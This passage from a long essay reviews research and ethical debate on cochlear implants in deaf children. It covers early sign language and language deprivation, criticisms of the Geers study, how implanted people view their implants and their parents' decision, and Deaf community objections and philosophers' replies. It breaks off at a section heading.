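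Researchers know less about teenagers. *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants* notes that there are few large studies of this kind, mostly from Australia and the United States, and that LOCHI does not seem to have examined its participants as teenagers.

### Language deprivation and the case for signing

Language deprivation is the lasting harm that comes from lacking full access to any language in early childhood. It is rare in hearing children, and most known cases among them involve extreme abuse or neglect. Hall, Hall and Caselli (2019) point out in *Deaf children need language, not (just) speech* that a hearing child who is slow to learn a first language usually has a language disorder, while a deaf child who is slow may not have been able to perceive enough language to learn from. Hall (2017) links the lack of accessible language to cognitive delays, poorer mental health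 and a lower quality of life.

The effects may also extend to languages learned later. *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness* describes an experiment in which deaf adults read German sentences, some with grammatical errors. Those who had signed from birth showed the same brain response to the errors as hearing German speakers. Those who had learned to sign late did not, even though their written German was about as good. This is only one experiment, but it fits the idea that a first language in any form prepares the brain for others.

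Tom Humphries, Wyatte Hall and others have argued from this that deaf children should have a sign language from the start, whether or not they get an implant. A child can see a sign language in full from the first weeks of life, before any surgery. A child who signs will therefore have a language even if the implant works badly, and can gain a second if it works well. Hall and colleagues call the goal "global language proficiency", meaning that a child masters at least one language on time, and that it matters less which one.

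The argument is for a precaution, so its strength depends on how large the risk is, what drawbacks the precaution has and whether it works. Hall and colleagues are persuasive about the risk, since poor spoken language is common even among early-implanted children from well-supported families. But they sometimes conflate having weak language with having almost none. A child whose English is at the tenth percentile is behind most classmates but still has a language, as do the one in ten hearing children who score at or below that level. A child with almost no usable language at five is in a far worse position, and most tests in the cohort studies do not show how many such children there are.

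Critics of early signing worry most about the burden on hearing parents, who have to learn a new language while caring for a baby and attending clinics. Many professionals have told these parents that signing would also slow their child's speech.

### The Geers study and its critics

The strongest evidence for that advice came in 2017 from the CDaCI cohort. In *Early Sign Language Exposure and Cochlear Implantation Benefits*, Ann Geers and colleagues compared 97 implanted children by whether their parents had never signed with them, had signed briefly or had kept signing for years. The children had their implants switched on at an average age of about 21 months. The researchers tested their spoken English at ages five to seven and again at nine to eleven.

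Children without early exposure to signing did better. Over 70% of them had age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39% of children whose parents had signed for three years or more, according to the abstract on Gallaudet University's website. Listeners could understand about 70% of what the first group said and 51% of what children exposed to signing said. The first group was also ahead in reading near the end of elementary school.

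Geers called this the most compelling support yet for focusing on spoken language. A co-author, Andrea Warner-Czyz, was more cautious. She said in Medical Xpress' *For children with cochlear implants, oral communication may provide better outcomes* (2017) that signing "may not provide the easiest route" for parents who want their child to speak and read as well as hearing children.

Signing could plausibly have this effect because hearing parents who are learning to sign often speak and sign at once. Wolfe suggests that they may limit what they say to the words they can also sign. The child would then hear fewer words and simpler sentences. If this is the cause, the problem is the parents' halting signing rather than sign language itself, and they could avoid it by using the two languages at different times.

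But poor speech could also lead to more signing. In *Methodological Concerns Suspend Interpretations*, a letter to the journal, Martin, Napoli and Smith (2017) point out that parents may continue signing, or start, because the implant is not helping much. They add that the children whose parents kept signing already had much weaker auditory perception at the outset and differed in family background. Half had mothers in the higher education category, compared with 69% in the comparison group. Geers and colleagues reported no statistically significant differences between the groups before implantation, but in groups this small, even a large difference can fail to reach significance.

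The analysis also left out forty eligible children who lacked follow-up data. Some of their families may have stopped attending because the implant helped little, and some may have switched entirely to signing. No one knows how including these children would have changed the comparison.

The study's definition of signing is another problem. Children were in a signing group if their parents reported using signs for at least 10% of communication. Those signs could be American Sign Language (ASL) or a system for signing English words while speaking. In another letter, Caselli, Hall and Lillo-Martin call this a fatal flaw, because a child can't acquire ASL from an artificial code or from a parent who knows little ASL. The researchers also didn't test any child's signing, so a child with weak English but fluent ASL would have counted as a poor result, the same as a child with weak English and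 no other language.

Hall and colleagues also re-examined the group that did best, the children who had never signed. At the first test, 49% of them scored below the 16th percentile in English, three times the expected share. By the second test, their scores no longer differed significantly from the norm, but Hall and colleagues add that this does not prove there was no difference. Even if these children did catch up, they had spent much of their early schooling behind in their only language.

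These criticisms mean that Geers's study doesn't prove that signing harms speech, but they don't show that signing helps it either. If the signing that hearing families commonly manage greatly improved spoken English, we would expect some trace of it in these results, unless the families who signed started at a considerable disadvantage. LOCHI and the Melbourne researchers also found better spoken language in families that did not sign, although the same doubts about cause and effect apply. Hall and colleagues cite an earlier review of this whole literature that judged the evidence insufficient and of poor quality.

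### Implanted children of Deaf parents

Studying implanted children whose parents sign fluently avoids the problem of halting signing. In *Spoken English Language Development in Native Signing Children With Cochlear Implants*, Davidson, Lillo-Martin and Chen Pichler (2013) tested five deaf children, aged four to six, each with at least one deaf parent who used ASL. The children had received implants between 16 and 35 months of age. The comparison group was 20 hearing children who also had deaf signing parents, so all the children were growing up with both ASL and English.

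The five implanted children did about as well as the hearing ones in vocabulary, general language and recognising the first sound of a word. All four who took the pronunciation test scored in the normal range. The researchers also compared the implanted children's general language scores with predictions from an earlier study of 76 implanted children who did not sign. All five beat their predicted combined score on the test's two parts. The child who had waited longest for an implant, and had used it for only 13 months, scored 92 for expression against a prediction of 60.

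This is good evidence that fluent signing from birth is compatible with good speech. A single clear case would refute the idea that signing makes good speech impossible, and Davidson and colleagues report several. The study is much weaker evidence that signing never slows speech, or that it helps. With five children, it could easily have missed a real difference from the hearing group, the same statistical point Hall and colleagues make against Geers. The families had volunteered, and every implanted child's mother had at least a bachelor's degree. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and do not claim that all children who sign from birth would do as well.

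It is also unclear how far the result carries over to hearing families. A Deaf mother can tell stories, argue and joke in ASL from the first day, while hearing parents usually have to learn the language first. The five children in this study had a complete language at home before their implants, which few deaf children of hearing parents have.

### When hearing parents sign

*Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* cites a study in which deaf children of hearing parents who encountered ASL by six months of age had sign vocabularies as large as the control group's. So parents do not have to be fluent at diagnosis for their child to make a good start. The article also reports that few details are available on how much or how well these parents sign.

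Delcenserie, Genesee and Champoux cite evidence in *Exposure to sign language prior and after cochlear implantation* that implanted children whose hearing parents are still learning to sign can reach age-appropriate vocabularies in both signed and spoken language. They conclude from their own study that early signing improves language and cognitive skills. Their result is the opposite of Geers's, but the families again chose whether to sign, and parents who learn a new language for their child may be unusually committed in other ways.

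Results from schools and support programmes are mixed. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* describes one comparison in which 66 implanted children taught with both speech and signs understood more spoken words than 81 taught with speech alone, though only among those implanted before age five. In another study it describes, children who used both spoke more fluently, but those who used speech alone were easier to understand. Davidson and colleagues point to a programme in Colorado that gave families listening therapy and weekly lessons from a fluent signer. On average, its implanted children understood grammar at an age-appropriate level between four and seven, and had typical expressive vocabularies by seven.

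A trial based on the Colorado programme would be a fairer test than any of the comparisons so far. Researchers can't ethically assign babies to grow up without a language, but they could offer some families, chosen at random, free lessons and regular visits from a fluent signer, while all the children received the usual implant care. A less demanding option, proposed in one of the letters about Geers's study, is to measure exposure to ASL during a period fixed in advance, test how much ASL the child has learned, and only then look at later English. Either design would help separate the effects of signing from the reasons families sign.

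### Speech, or any language?

Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because the two sides measure success differently. Suppose one six-year-old with an implant scores 90 in spoken English and knows no sign language, while another scores 80 and signs as well as a Deaf child of the same age. Researchers measuring only spoken English would favour the first child's result, while those measuring whether each child had mastered at least one language would favour the second's. A similar problem arises with children who grow up with two spoken languages, who may know fewer words in each language than other children but as many or more in total.

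Neither measure is neutral. Most deaf children have hearing relatives, neighbours and teachers who do not sign, so ten points of English may matter a lot in daily life. A child fluent in ASL can't say much to grandparents who know only twenty signs. But English tests don't measure how signing helps a child communicate in the bath, at the swimming pool or at night, when the processor is off. They also show little of the effort that listening takes. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that deaf children who rely on listening get tired from concentrating, even when they score well.

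Parents also differ in how they weigh the average result against the worst one. Those who want the best chance of excellent speech might read the Geers study and decide to concentrate on speech alone. Those who most want to avoid leaving their child without a secure language would have reason to sign even if signing lowered English scores by a few points on average, which no study has yet established. For them, the evidence favours starting to sign at diagnosis, because a child who misses a first language may never fully make up the loss. Harm to speech is unproven and probably modest if the child also hears plenty of speech.

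That conclusion assumes the family can get good teaching. Advice to sign is of little use to parents who live hours from the nearest fluent signer or can't afford lessons. A few dozen signs for food and bedtime will not protect a child from language deprivation. Hall and colleagues report that only 1% to 2% of deaf children worldwide are in schools that teach in a sign language.

### LEAD-K

Language Equality and Acquisition for Deaf Kids (LEAD-K), an American campaign led by deaf advocates, tries to catch language delay before it becomes permanent. It aims for every deaf child to start kindergarten with the language skills they need in order to learn, in ASL, English or both. California passed a law on the LEAD-K model in 2015. It required the state to select language milestones for deaf children from birth to five, publish them for parents and give teachers ways to check each child's progress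 in both languages. If a child is not progressing, the professionals responsible for the child's education must explain why and recommend what to do. Many other states have since adopted versions of the law.

A child can meet the milestones in English alone or in ASL alone, so no family is obliged to sign. Even so, the Alexander Graham Bell Association, which promotes listening and spoken language for deaf children, opposed early bills. Some supporters of spoken language worried that officials would use the checks to steer families towards ASL.

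Regular testing in both languages would fill the largest gap in the research, because it would record how well children sign, as well as how well they speak, before anyone knew how their implants had turned out. How much it would help the children depends on what happens after a poor result. A two-year-old who is behind in both languages needs more hours with people who use one of them fluently, which testing alone doesn't provide.

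## What do people implanted as children say about it once they have grown up?

When researchers have asked people who received a cochlear implant as children, most have said they are glad to have it. Researchers have less often asked what they think of their parents' decision, which is a separate matter. A person can rely on an implant every day and still wish their parents had learned to sign, or get little from it and still think their parents chose sensibly. Studies tend to miss the people most likely to be unhappy, so the published figures may understate regret.

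### What they think of the decision

The most direct evidence comes from Britain. Alexandra Wheeler, Sue Archbold and Susan Gregory invited 128 young people, chosen at random from two implant programmes, and interviewed 29 of them, aged 13 to 17. Most had used an implant for at least seven years, so they had received it by about age ten. According to Gregory's booklet on the study, *Cochlear implants* (2007), none of those who got their implant when young criticised their parents for the decision or resented having had no part in it. Some were grateful, and one had been too young to understand and was "ok with that". Teenagers who got an implant after the age of 12 usually had more say, and two of them had refused it for a while.

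The interviewers also asked the teenagers what they would advise the parents of a young deaf child. Most favoured an implant, but one listed the years of speech therapy and hospital visits, the likelihood of another operation and the chance that the device would not work. Another suggested that a teenager who had lost their hearing in an accident try hearing aids first, because with an implant "you can't really change back". Teenagers probably voice doubts more easily when asked for advice like this than when asked whether their own parents were wrong.

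Even if the 29 people, none of them critical, were a random sample of implanted teenagers, as many as about one in ten implanted teenagers could still be critical. The 29 were also less than a quarter of those invited.

For *Exploring the experiences of teenagers with cochlear implants*, Watson, Verschuur and Lathlean interviewed ten British teenagers aged 14 to 16 and analysed nine of the interviews. The nine had received their first implant between the ages of 14 months and 14 years. They generally thought it had been worth it in the end, but seven remembered being very anxious before surgery, and one of these said he "almost had a nervous breakdown". Five of the seven, including him, were talking about a second implant, which they got when they were older. People who approve of having had surgery as babies do so without any memory of the operation or the first weeks afterwards.

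Adults gave similarly positive answers in *Young Adults with CI Matter* (2024), a survey by CIICA, an international network that campaigns for implant users. It covers 105 people from 25 countries, aged 18 to 43, who had received an implant before they were 18, just over half of them by the age of five. Of the 84 who answered when asked how satisfied they were with the implant, 59 were very satisfied, 23 were satisfied and two were not. Many explained that their parents had decided for them because they were too young, but the report gives no figure for how many thought the decision was right.

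Their complaints were mostly about upkeep. A parent who chooses an implant for a baby also commits the future adult to decades of repairs, programming and new processors. About a third of those surveyed did not get regular upgrades, and a 29-year-old in Mexico had used the same processor for 20 years because a new one was too expensive. Several people were frightened by how much they depended on the device. One wrote that "we could be deaf again in a snap", and ten of the 29 British teenagers also worried about it failing.

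People can also approve of a decision that turned out badly. All 14 people interviewed for *First generation CI recipients*, a German-language study, thought their decision to have an implant had been right. One had become deaf from meningitis at age one, got no useful hearing from the implant and no longer used it. This person still did not regret getting it and would recommend it to anyone, but said the decision is always your own. People implanted as babies did not make that decision themselves, and may judge a poor result differently because someone else chose for them.

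### Deaf, hearing or both

Researchers commonly sort people's answers about identity into four types, which Mulderrig and Rogers, in *Deaf Cultural Identification, Cochlear Implants, and Life Satisfaction*, trace to a theory that Glickman published in 1993:

- **Hearing:** the person identifies with hearing people and sees deafness much as they do.
- **Deaf** (or "immersion"): the person identifies with the Deaf community and feels strongly positive about being deaf.
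- **Bicultural:** the person identifies with both communities.
- **Marginal:** the person's loyalty shifts between the two, or they don't feel that they belong to either.

Questionnaires typically measure how much a person agrees with statements expressing each outlook. Someone can agree with more than one outlook, so the labels describe leanings rather than separate groups.

Implanted people most often identify as bicultural or hearing. In *Growing up with a cochlear implant* (2012), Spencer, Tomblin and Gantz followed up 41 of the 61 eligible people from the first two groups of profoundly deaf children to get implants in a large American research programme. Most had a "dual identity", meaning they felt as comfortable with Deaf people as with hearing people, and as a group they were very satisfied with their lives. Spencer and colleagues conclude that this should reduce fears that implanted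 children will grow up without a culture. The participants' answers support that conclusion, but the 20 people who did not take part might have answered differently.

In *Patient-centered empirical research on ethically relevant psychosocial and cultural aspects* (2023), Schulz, Harzheim and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of cochlear implants and found a similar but less clear pattern. Implanted people tended towards a bicultural or hearing identity, while deaf people without implants leaned more towards Deaf culture. Some people who did not sign did not feel they fully belonged to either the deaf or the hearing world. In *The Relationship Between Cochlear Implants and Deaf Identity* (2017), Chapman and Dammeyer also found a link between having an implant and type of identity in a national survey of deaf adults in Denmark. These findings do not show that implants caused these identities,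 because hearing parents are more likely than Deaf parents to choose an implant for their child and would have raised the child among hearing people anyway.

The proportions also vary widely between groups. In *Teenagers and Young Adults Who Are Deaf or Hard of Hearing* (2023), 79% of participants had a hearing identity, 20% were bicultural and 1% were Deaf. Those with a hearing identity signed less with friends, with family and at work. Among the British teenagers in Gregory's booklet, about a fifth considered themselves hearing. Nearly half of the teenagers in the booklet went to special schools, a higher share than usual for implanted teenagers.

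A teenager who says they are "both deaf and hearing" may mean that they hear with the processor on and are deaf with it off, or that they have friends in both communities and can speak and sign. Watson and colleagues summarise one common attitude as "deaf not Deaf", and in *Exploring the psychosocial experiences of adolescents*, most of 11 teenagers with two implants described themselves as hearing and deaf but not culturally Deaf. A teenager like this might count as bicultural on a loosely worded questionnaire even if they don't know any Deaf people.

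Goldblat and Most (2018), in *Cultural Identity of Young Deaf Adults with Cochlear Implants*, used separate scales for a bicultural identity that leans towards hearing people and one that leans towards Deaf people. They compared deaf people with implants, deaf people without them and hard-of-hearing people, 141 teenagers and young adults in all. The implanted group resembled the hard-of-hearing group, except that they had a stronger Deaf-leaning bicultural identity.

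In all three groups, participants who were proficient in speech or sign had well-established bicultural identities, while those proficient in neither had no clear cultural identity. This fits the worry about language deprivation, since it is hard to join a community if you can't talk to its members. But belonging to a community could also improve people's language skills by giving them more practice.

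Other people's acceptance matters too. In *Entering the World of Sounds* (Melissourgou, Sideris and Nikolopoulos, 2022), Melissourgou describes losing her hearing to meningitis at eight and getting an implant the following year. When she met the Deaf community at 17, its members were at first suspicious of her because she had an implant and could not sign. She then learned to sign so she could communicate with them. A questionnaire about how she saw herself would not have covered the community's reaction to her.

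### The answer depends on who is asked

Parents and teachers can describe a child's identity quite differently. In Punch and Hyde's Australian surveys, two-thirds of parents thought that the child comfortably shared deaf and hearing identities, compared with slightly more than a third of teachers. Almost 60% of parents and 30% of teachers said that the child functioned like a child with normal hearing. Similar shares of parents and teachers, close to 30%, thought that the child had developed a deaf identity.

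Part of the gap may arise because parents and teachers were not necessarily describing the same children. Respondents could also answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed, so some teachers who did not report a comfortable mix may have been unsure. But parents and teachers also see children in different places. A child who chats easily at home may spend lunchtime at school pretending to follow the conversation. Parents who chose the implant may also want to believe that it has left their child at ease in both the deaf and hearing worlds.

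A parent's answer about a ten-year-old may also soon be out of date. Teachers told Punch and Hyde in interviews that some students moved towards a deaf or bicultural identity during adolescence.

### Quality of life compared with hearing peers

Quality-of-life questionnaires cover topics such as health, mood, self-esteem, family, friends and school. *Measures of quality of life in children with cochlear implant* (Morettin, dos Santos and colleagues, 2015) reviewed ten studies published up to 2011. In one study of 29 Austrian children and teenagers, those aged 8 to 12 had a below-average quality of life, while those aged 13 to 16 reported a normal one. A larger study of 84 children and teenagers found no overall difference from hearing children, but its younger group was happier than its older one. The children in both studies had typically received their implants at three or later, so the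 results may not apply to children implanted in infancy.

In a newer Swedish study of early implantation, *Self-reported mental health in teenagers who received CI*, Persson and Löfkvist (2026) compared 26 implanted teenagers with 57 hearing ones. The implanted teenagers were about 15 and had received their first implant at 14.5 months on average. Teenagers and parents separately filled in a questionnaire on emotional and behavioural difficulties, which is a narrower measure than quality of life.

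| Average score (higher means more difficulties) | Implanted teenagers | Their parents | Hearing teenagers | Their parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, out of 40 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Emotional symptoms, out of 10 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Problems with peers, out of 10 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The two groups of teenagers did not differ significantly in their own scores, although a sample of 26 could easily miss a modest difference. But parents of implanted teenagers reported about twice as many difficulties in total as parents of hearing teenagers, and more than three times as many problems with peers. A researcher who asked only the parents might conclude that implanted teenagers were struggling socially.

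It isn't clear whether the parents or the teenagers are closer to the truth. Parents may worry more about a deaf child's friendships than the child does, or teenagers may not notice, or not want to admit, what they miss in a group. But parents in both groups were more optimistic than the teenagers about emotional symptoms, probably because teenagers hide a good deal of unhappiness. In the earlier studies, too, neither side was consistently more positive. Children aged four to seven rated their quality of life higher than their parents did, while parents of 12- to 16-year-olds thought things were going better at school than the teenagers did.

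The Swedish result applies mainly to children whose implants had worked reasonably well. Persson and Löfkvist invited only teenagers who followed the mainstream curriculum in Swedish-speaking schools, and excluded anyone who had not used their implant full time during childhood. Among teenagers who reported clear difficulties, those with implants had had the difficulties for longer than those without.

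### People who stop using the implant

The share of people who stop using their implants depends on how stopping is defined. *Rates of long-term cochlear implant use in children* (2014) defined regular use as at least eight hours a day. By that measure, 93.2% of patients were still regular users after five years and 87.7% after ten. The rest include people who wear the device for fewer hours. *Time course from cochlear implant surgery to non-use for congenitally deaf recipients* (Killan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier studies that put complete non-use at about 3%.

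Killan and colleagues searched the records of a regional implant service in England for people born deaf who had received an implant as children at least ten years earlier and no longer used one. They found 17 people, who had received the implant at a median age of four and stopped using it at a median age of 17, after between four and 25 years of use. Some stopped at around 9 to 11, near the move to secondary school, and others in early adulthood. A study that followed them only to age 12 would have counted most as users.

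All 17 communicated mainly through sign or gesture, and 13 had been at least three when they got the implant. Some had additional disabilities, faulty devices or difficult family circumstances, and most had several of these risk factors. People who get little from an implant have more reason to rely on sign, so signing may not be why these 17 stopped using theirs.

Some people stopped using the device despite good early results. Three years after surgery, the 14 people with scores on a parent-rated listening scale averaged 76.5%. Scores for using speech, available for nine people, averaged 43.1%. A child may respond well to sound without finding speech a practical way to communicate.

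*Cochlear Implant Nonuse* (2020) reports why 11 adults stopped using their implants. They gave several reasons, the most prominent being limits on what they could hear with the implant and a growing d/Deaf identity. These two are hard to separate, because someone who hears poorly may look for a community where hearing matters less, and after finding one may no longer think listening is worth the effort.

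People who got implants more recently may be less likely to stop using them. Killan and colleagues found no non-users among those born deaf who had surgery between 2007 and mid-2013. These children probably benefited from earlier diagnosis and better support, but many have not yet reached early adulthood, when some of the older group stopped.

### Who the studies miss

Implant clinics are the easiest place to find people with implants, but those who have stopped using the device have little reason to attend. Killan and colleagues describe a study of 100 recipients that found no non-users. The study had left out people who lost contact with the clinic and people who refused a replacement after surgeons removed their implant. Non-users also have little reason to join a user network, so it's unsurprising that nobody in CIICA's survey had stopped wearing their implant.

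The 2014 study of long-term use reached 402 of about 474 patients, a good response rate, but the missing patients could still change the result. If none of them wore their implant regularly, the ten-year figure would fall from 87.7% to roughly 74%. That assumption is extreme, but the true figure could well lie between the two.

How researchers conduct interviews can also discourage criticism. Watson and colleagues recruited some teenagers by emailing their parents. The implant centre required a staff member to be in the room during interviews and asked the parents to stay too. A 15-year-old would need courage to say in front of them that the operation had been a mistake. The researchers also discarded the only interview that used a sign language interpreter, because the interpreter had changed the questions and brought the teenager's father into the conversation. This was reasonable, but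 it excluded the only participant who needed an interpreter.

Other people are missing because researchers define success too narrowly. Gallaudet University's *Deaf Cochlear Implant Users Perspectives on Successful Device Outcome Measures* describes a project on what implant users who prefer American Sign Language think an implant is for and what they would count as a good result. Some may want it mainly to hear music, traffic and alarms, and be quite content with an implant that would be counted as a failure on a speech test.

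Even with better sampling, nobody can report on the life they did not have. One young adult quoted in CIICA's *Young Adults with Cochlear Implants* (2025) had always heard through an implant, "so it's all I know". Melissourgou has experienced hearing, deafness and life with an implant, so she can compare all three, but she did not grow up signing. Deaf adults who did grow up signing can describe that life, but they can't say how they would have felt with an early implant. Researchers can compare how satisfied the two groups are, but they can't find out what a particular person would have thought after a different childhood. A separate question is whether a person's approval can justify a choice that helped to form them.

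A better study would use surgical records to try to trace everyone who received an implant as a child at several hospitals over a fixed period, including those who later stopped using it. It would also recruit deaf people of the same age who never had one. Interviewers with no connection to the clinics would talk to participants at about 15, 25 and 35, without their parents present, in whichever of speech or sign each person preferred. They would ask separately about the device, the parents' decision and what the person wishes had gone differently, and let people give mixed answers. They could also ask what participants would choose for a deaf baby of their own, and why. The researchers would report how many people they could not trace and, where the law allowed, check old clinic records to see whether these people had been doing worse than the rest at their last visit.

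## What have Deaf communities objected to, and how have their critics replied?

Deaf adults have objected to implants in children on several grounds. Some objections were about evidence, and later research has partly resolved them. Others are about whether deafness needs treating at all, which test scores can't settle.

Most of the objections appeared together in *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991), a position paper from the US National Association of the Deaf (NAD). The NAD's board approved it that February, seven months after the FDA approved the Nucleus 22 implant for children. Harlan Lane, a hearing psychologist who studied Deaf culture, chaired the task force that wrote it. The task force called the FDA's decision "unsound scientifically, procedurally, and ethically".

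The manufacturer had submitted results for 200 children. Lane's task force saw no evidence that the device helped children who became deaf early to understand speech, learn English or do better at school, and nobody had studied how these children would fare as deaf adults. The FDA had formally consulted surgeons, scientists, manufacturers and parents, but no organisation of deaf people. The NAD asked the agency to withdraw its approval and asked hospitals to refuse to implant children who had become deaf early.

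### Is deafness a harm or a difference?

If deafness is a way of being human, not an injury, surgery on a healthy baby needs a different justification from the usual medical one. Lane and Grodin (1997), in *Ethical issues in cochlear implant surgery*, describe Deaf people as a linguistic and cultural minority whose members usually have hearing parents and doctors, who hold quite different values about language and speech. Lane and Bahan (1998), in *Ethics of cochlear implantation in young children*, say the ethical dilemmas of implanting children arise because this minority exists.

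The philosopher Robert Sparrow sets out the case in more detail in *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005). He notes that many Deaf people say they would not want to hear even if they could, and that some Deaf couples hope for a deaf child. Unless we assume that these couples don't care about their children, he argues, they must believe that deafness does no harm. Sparrow adds that much of the disadvantage of deafness comes from how hearing people have arranged society. If everyone signed, for example, deaf people would have no trouble talking to their neighbours.

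Sparrow thinks it is circular to answer that hearing is a normal human ability, because hearing counts as one only if we have already decided that deaf people fall outside the normal range. Men and women also have different bodily abilities, but we don't conclude that one sex is disabled.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends a general version of this position in *The Minority Body* (2016). On Barnes's "mere difference" view, a disability does not by itself make a person worse off overall. It can still rule out some good things, as deafness rules out hearing music, and it can make life hard in a society designed for other people. The opposing "bad difference" view is that disabled people would tend to be worse off even if nobody treated them unfairly.

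In *Ethics of cochlear implantation in young children* (1996), the implant surgeon Thomas Balkany and colleagues accused Deaf leaders of contradicting themselves by denying that deafness is a disability while supporting disability benefits for deaf people. This is not much of a contradiction, because someone who thinks that society causes the disadvantage can consistently ask society to compensate for it.

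Bonnie Tucker, a law professor who is deaf, made a more practical argument in 1998. She accepted that deaf people are free to refuse an implant, but argued that those who could correct their deafness and choose not to should not expect others to pay the full cost of accommodating it. Even if her argument holds for adults, it does not apply to someone whose parents refused on their behalf, because that person did not make the choice.

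The testimony of Deaf adults is also open to challenge. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that a deaf person can reasonably be glad to be deaf even if their parents should have chosen a cure, so gladness alone does not show that the parents were right to decline one.

On the mere-difference view, being deaf is neither better nor worse than being hearing, so giving a baby some hearing does not make the baby worse off. The view therefore removes one reason for parents to choose the operation, but doesn't give them a reason to refuse it. Any objection must rest on something else, such as the risks of surgery, the loss of a community or the wrong of deciding for someone.

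Lane's task force gave one such reason in the NAD's paper, arguing that most Americans would not want to change a child's biology to let the child join the majority, even to spare them the burdens of belonging to a minority. Few people would lighten a Black child's skin to protect them from racism, for instance. But lighter skin would only spare the child other people's prejudice, while hearing also gives a child music, warning sounds and easier access to the language their parents already speak. Even if the disadvantages of deafness are mostly social, parents have to decide for the society their child will live in, where most people don't sign.

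### Does a deaf baby already belong to the Deaf community?

Some Deaf advocates have described Deaf culture as the "birthright" of every deaf child. Robert Crouch made a milder argument in *Letting the deaf be Deaf* (1997), that parents who decline an implant do not condemn their child to silence, because the child can join a community with its own language, history and values. An implant followed by years of speech training could make joining harder.

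That same year, the bioethicist Dena Davis replied to Lane and Grodin that a physical characteristic does not make anyone a member of a culture. A newborn with hearing parents has never met a Deaf person and knows no sign language, so choosing an implant does not take the baby out of a community. Even Sparrow, who defends Deaf culture, calls such children only "potential members", because membership requires signing and participation as well as deafness.

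Davis seems right about this, but a deaf baby is not yet a member of the parents' hearing culture either, and cannot easily pick up its language in the ordinary way. The child could join the Deaf or the hearing community, and won't necessarily communicate most easily in the parents' own.

The question also has some legal importance. The World Federation of the Deaf (WFD), a federation of Deaf organisations from 136 countries, cites Article 30 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in its *Position Paper on the Right to Sign Language* (2024). Article 30 protects the right of children in a linguistic minority to use that minority's language, so it helps the WFD only if a deaf newborn in a hearing family already belongs to one. But the WFD also relies on disability rights, which support its main demand of free sign language teaching for families whether or not the baby has a culture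 yet.

### Would implants end a culture?

Few deaf children inherit Deaf culture from their parents. As Sparrow explains, it survives through schools, clubs and friendships, and needs children from hearing families to keep joining. If those families choose implants and speech, schools and clubs lose members and Deaf people have fewer people to talk to in their first language. This harms living people, so the argument does not depend on a culture having interests of its own.

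Some Deaf people have called this genocide. Others prefer "ethnocide", which means destroying a culture without killing its members and is closer to what they fear. History helps explain the harsher word. In *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future*, Gallaudet University, which was founded for deaf students, recalls that an international congress of educators voted in 1880 to remove sign languages from deaf schools. Nazi Germany later sterilised thousands of deaf people. Gallaudet asks people to remember that those responsible claimed to be acting for deaf people's benefit, as today's researchers do, though it does not equate the two groups.

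Balkany and colleagues saw another contradiction in Deaf leaders' claims that implants don't work and that they work well enough to eliminate deafness. But both claims could be true. The number of signers depends on which language children learn, and only indirectly on how well they hear. An implant can therefore leave many children with poor speech and still shrink the signing community, if their families avoid signing in the hope that it will work.

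The philosopher Neil Levy gave a more serious reply in *Reconsidering Cochlear Implants* (2002). He argues that the large disadvantages of deafness could be corrected only by measures that would themselves end Deaf culture. The article's subtitle refers to Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where hereditary deafness was common from the late seventeenth century to the early twentieth. The anthropologist Nora Groce used records and interviews with elderly islanders to reconstruct a community where hearing people commonly knew how to sign, and deaf people married, worked and took part in town affairs much like everyone else.

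Martha's Vineyard is good evidence that society causes much of the disadvantage of deafness. It also gives Levy some support, since the deaf islanders mixed so fully with their neighbours that they had little need for a separate Deaf community. But it doesn't show that universal signing would end Deaf culture today. Deaf people now have national organisations, a literature and a shared history, and a culture doesn't normally disappear because outsiders learn its language. The island also doesn't show that a modern country could achieve universal signing. It was a small farming and fishing community where many people had deaf relatives, whereas most people now have little reason to become fluent in a sign language.

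Levy also argues that banning implants to save Deaf culture would mainly burden the deaf children of hearing parents, who are not members of that culture and owe it no more than anyone else does. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to forbid implants or shame parents out of choosing them, because a child should not have to go without hearing to keep a community large enough for others.

This reply is less effective on public policy. A state that pays for implants but not for families to learn to sign is helping to shrink a minority, when it could pay for both. If implanted children also signed, many more of them could take part in Deaf life, and their parents would give up nothing for the culture's sake except the time it takes to learn.

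### What parents learn before they decide

The first experts hearing parents meet after a diagnosis are usually clinicians, who may present surgery as the obvious next step. Campbell (2005) argues in *Selling the Cochlear Implant* that promoting deafness as treatable discourages people from asking what counts as normal.

The sociologist Laura Mauldin, who grew up around deaf people, studied parents and professionals in and around New York City for *Parents of Deaf Children with Cochlear Implants*, and later turned the research into a book, *Made to Hear*. Mauldin describes clinicians who talk about deafness less as a fault in the ear than as a problem of a developing brain that needs training. Mothers do much of the daily work of that training. Parents who come to believe that every hour of listening counts may start to see signing as a waste of time, even when nobody has told them not to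 sign.

Mauldin does not portray the parents as deceived. According to Pacific Standard's *When Deafness Is Medicalized*, a review of the book, Mauldin neither condemns nor glorifies the implant and looks for common ground between doctors and Deaf people. Fieldwork like Mauldin's can show how a clinic influences parents, but not how many would have decided differently with other advice. Many hearing parents would probably choose an implant whatever the advice, because they want their child to share their language.

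There is also evidence of bias in the other direction. Sorkin, who promotes implants, describes an American survey of 148 parents whose implanted children were six or younger. Only 31% had received information about implants from the early intervention professionals who support families after a diagnosis. About two-thirds thought the advice on communication was at least somewhat biased or focused on one option, and 57% said the bias was towards signing. These parents had all chosen implants, so they may have been quicker to notice advice against their choice.

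The British Deaf Association, by contrast, said in 2024 that professionals were still telling British parents not to sign, and that the government did not fund sign language lessons for these families. Both accounts could be accurate, since the advice a family gets varies by country, service and professional.

Few people on either side openly defend giving parents less information. Lantos quotes an NAD spokesperson who said hearing parents needed "contact with deaf people" to make an educated decision, but did not question whether they were qualified to decide. *Children with cochlear implants* (2004), by Christiansen and Leigh of Gallaudet, surveyed families with implanted children. In a comment published with the article, John Niparko, the surgeon who led the CDaCI study, also called for a fully informed decision and for sharing factual information across the cultural divide.

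### Early promises, and the discouragement of signing

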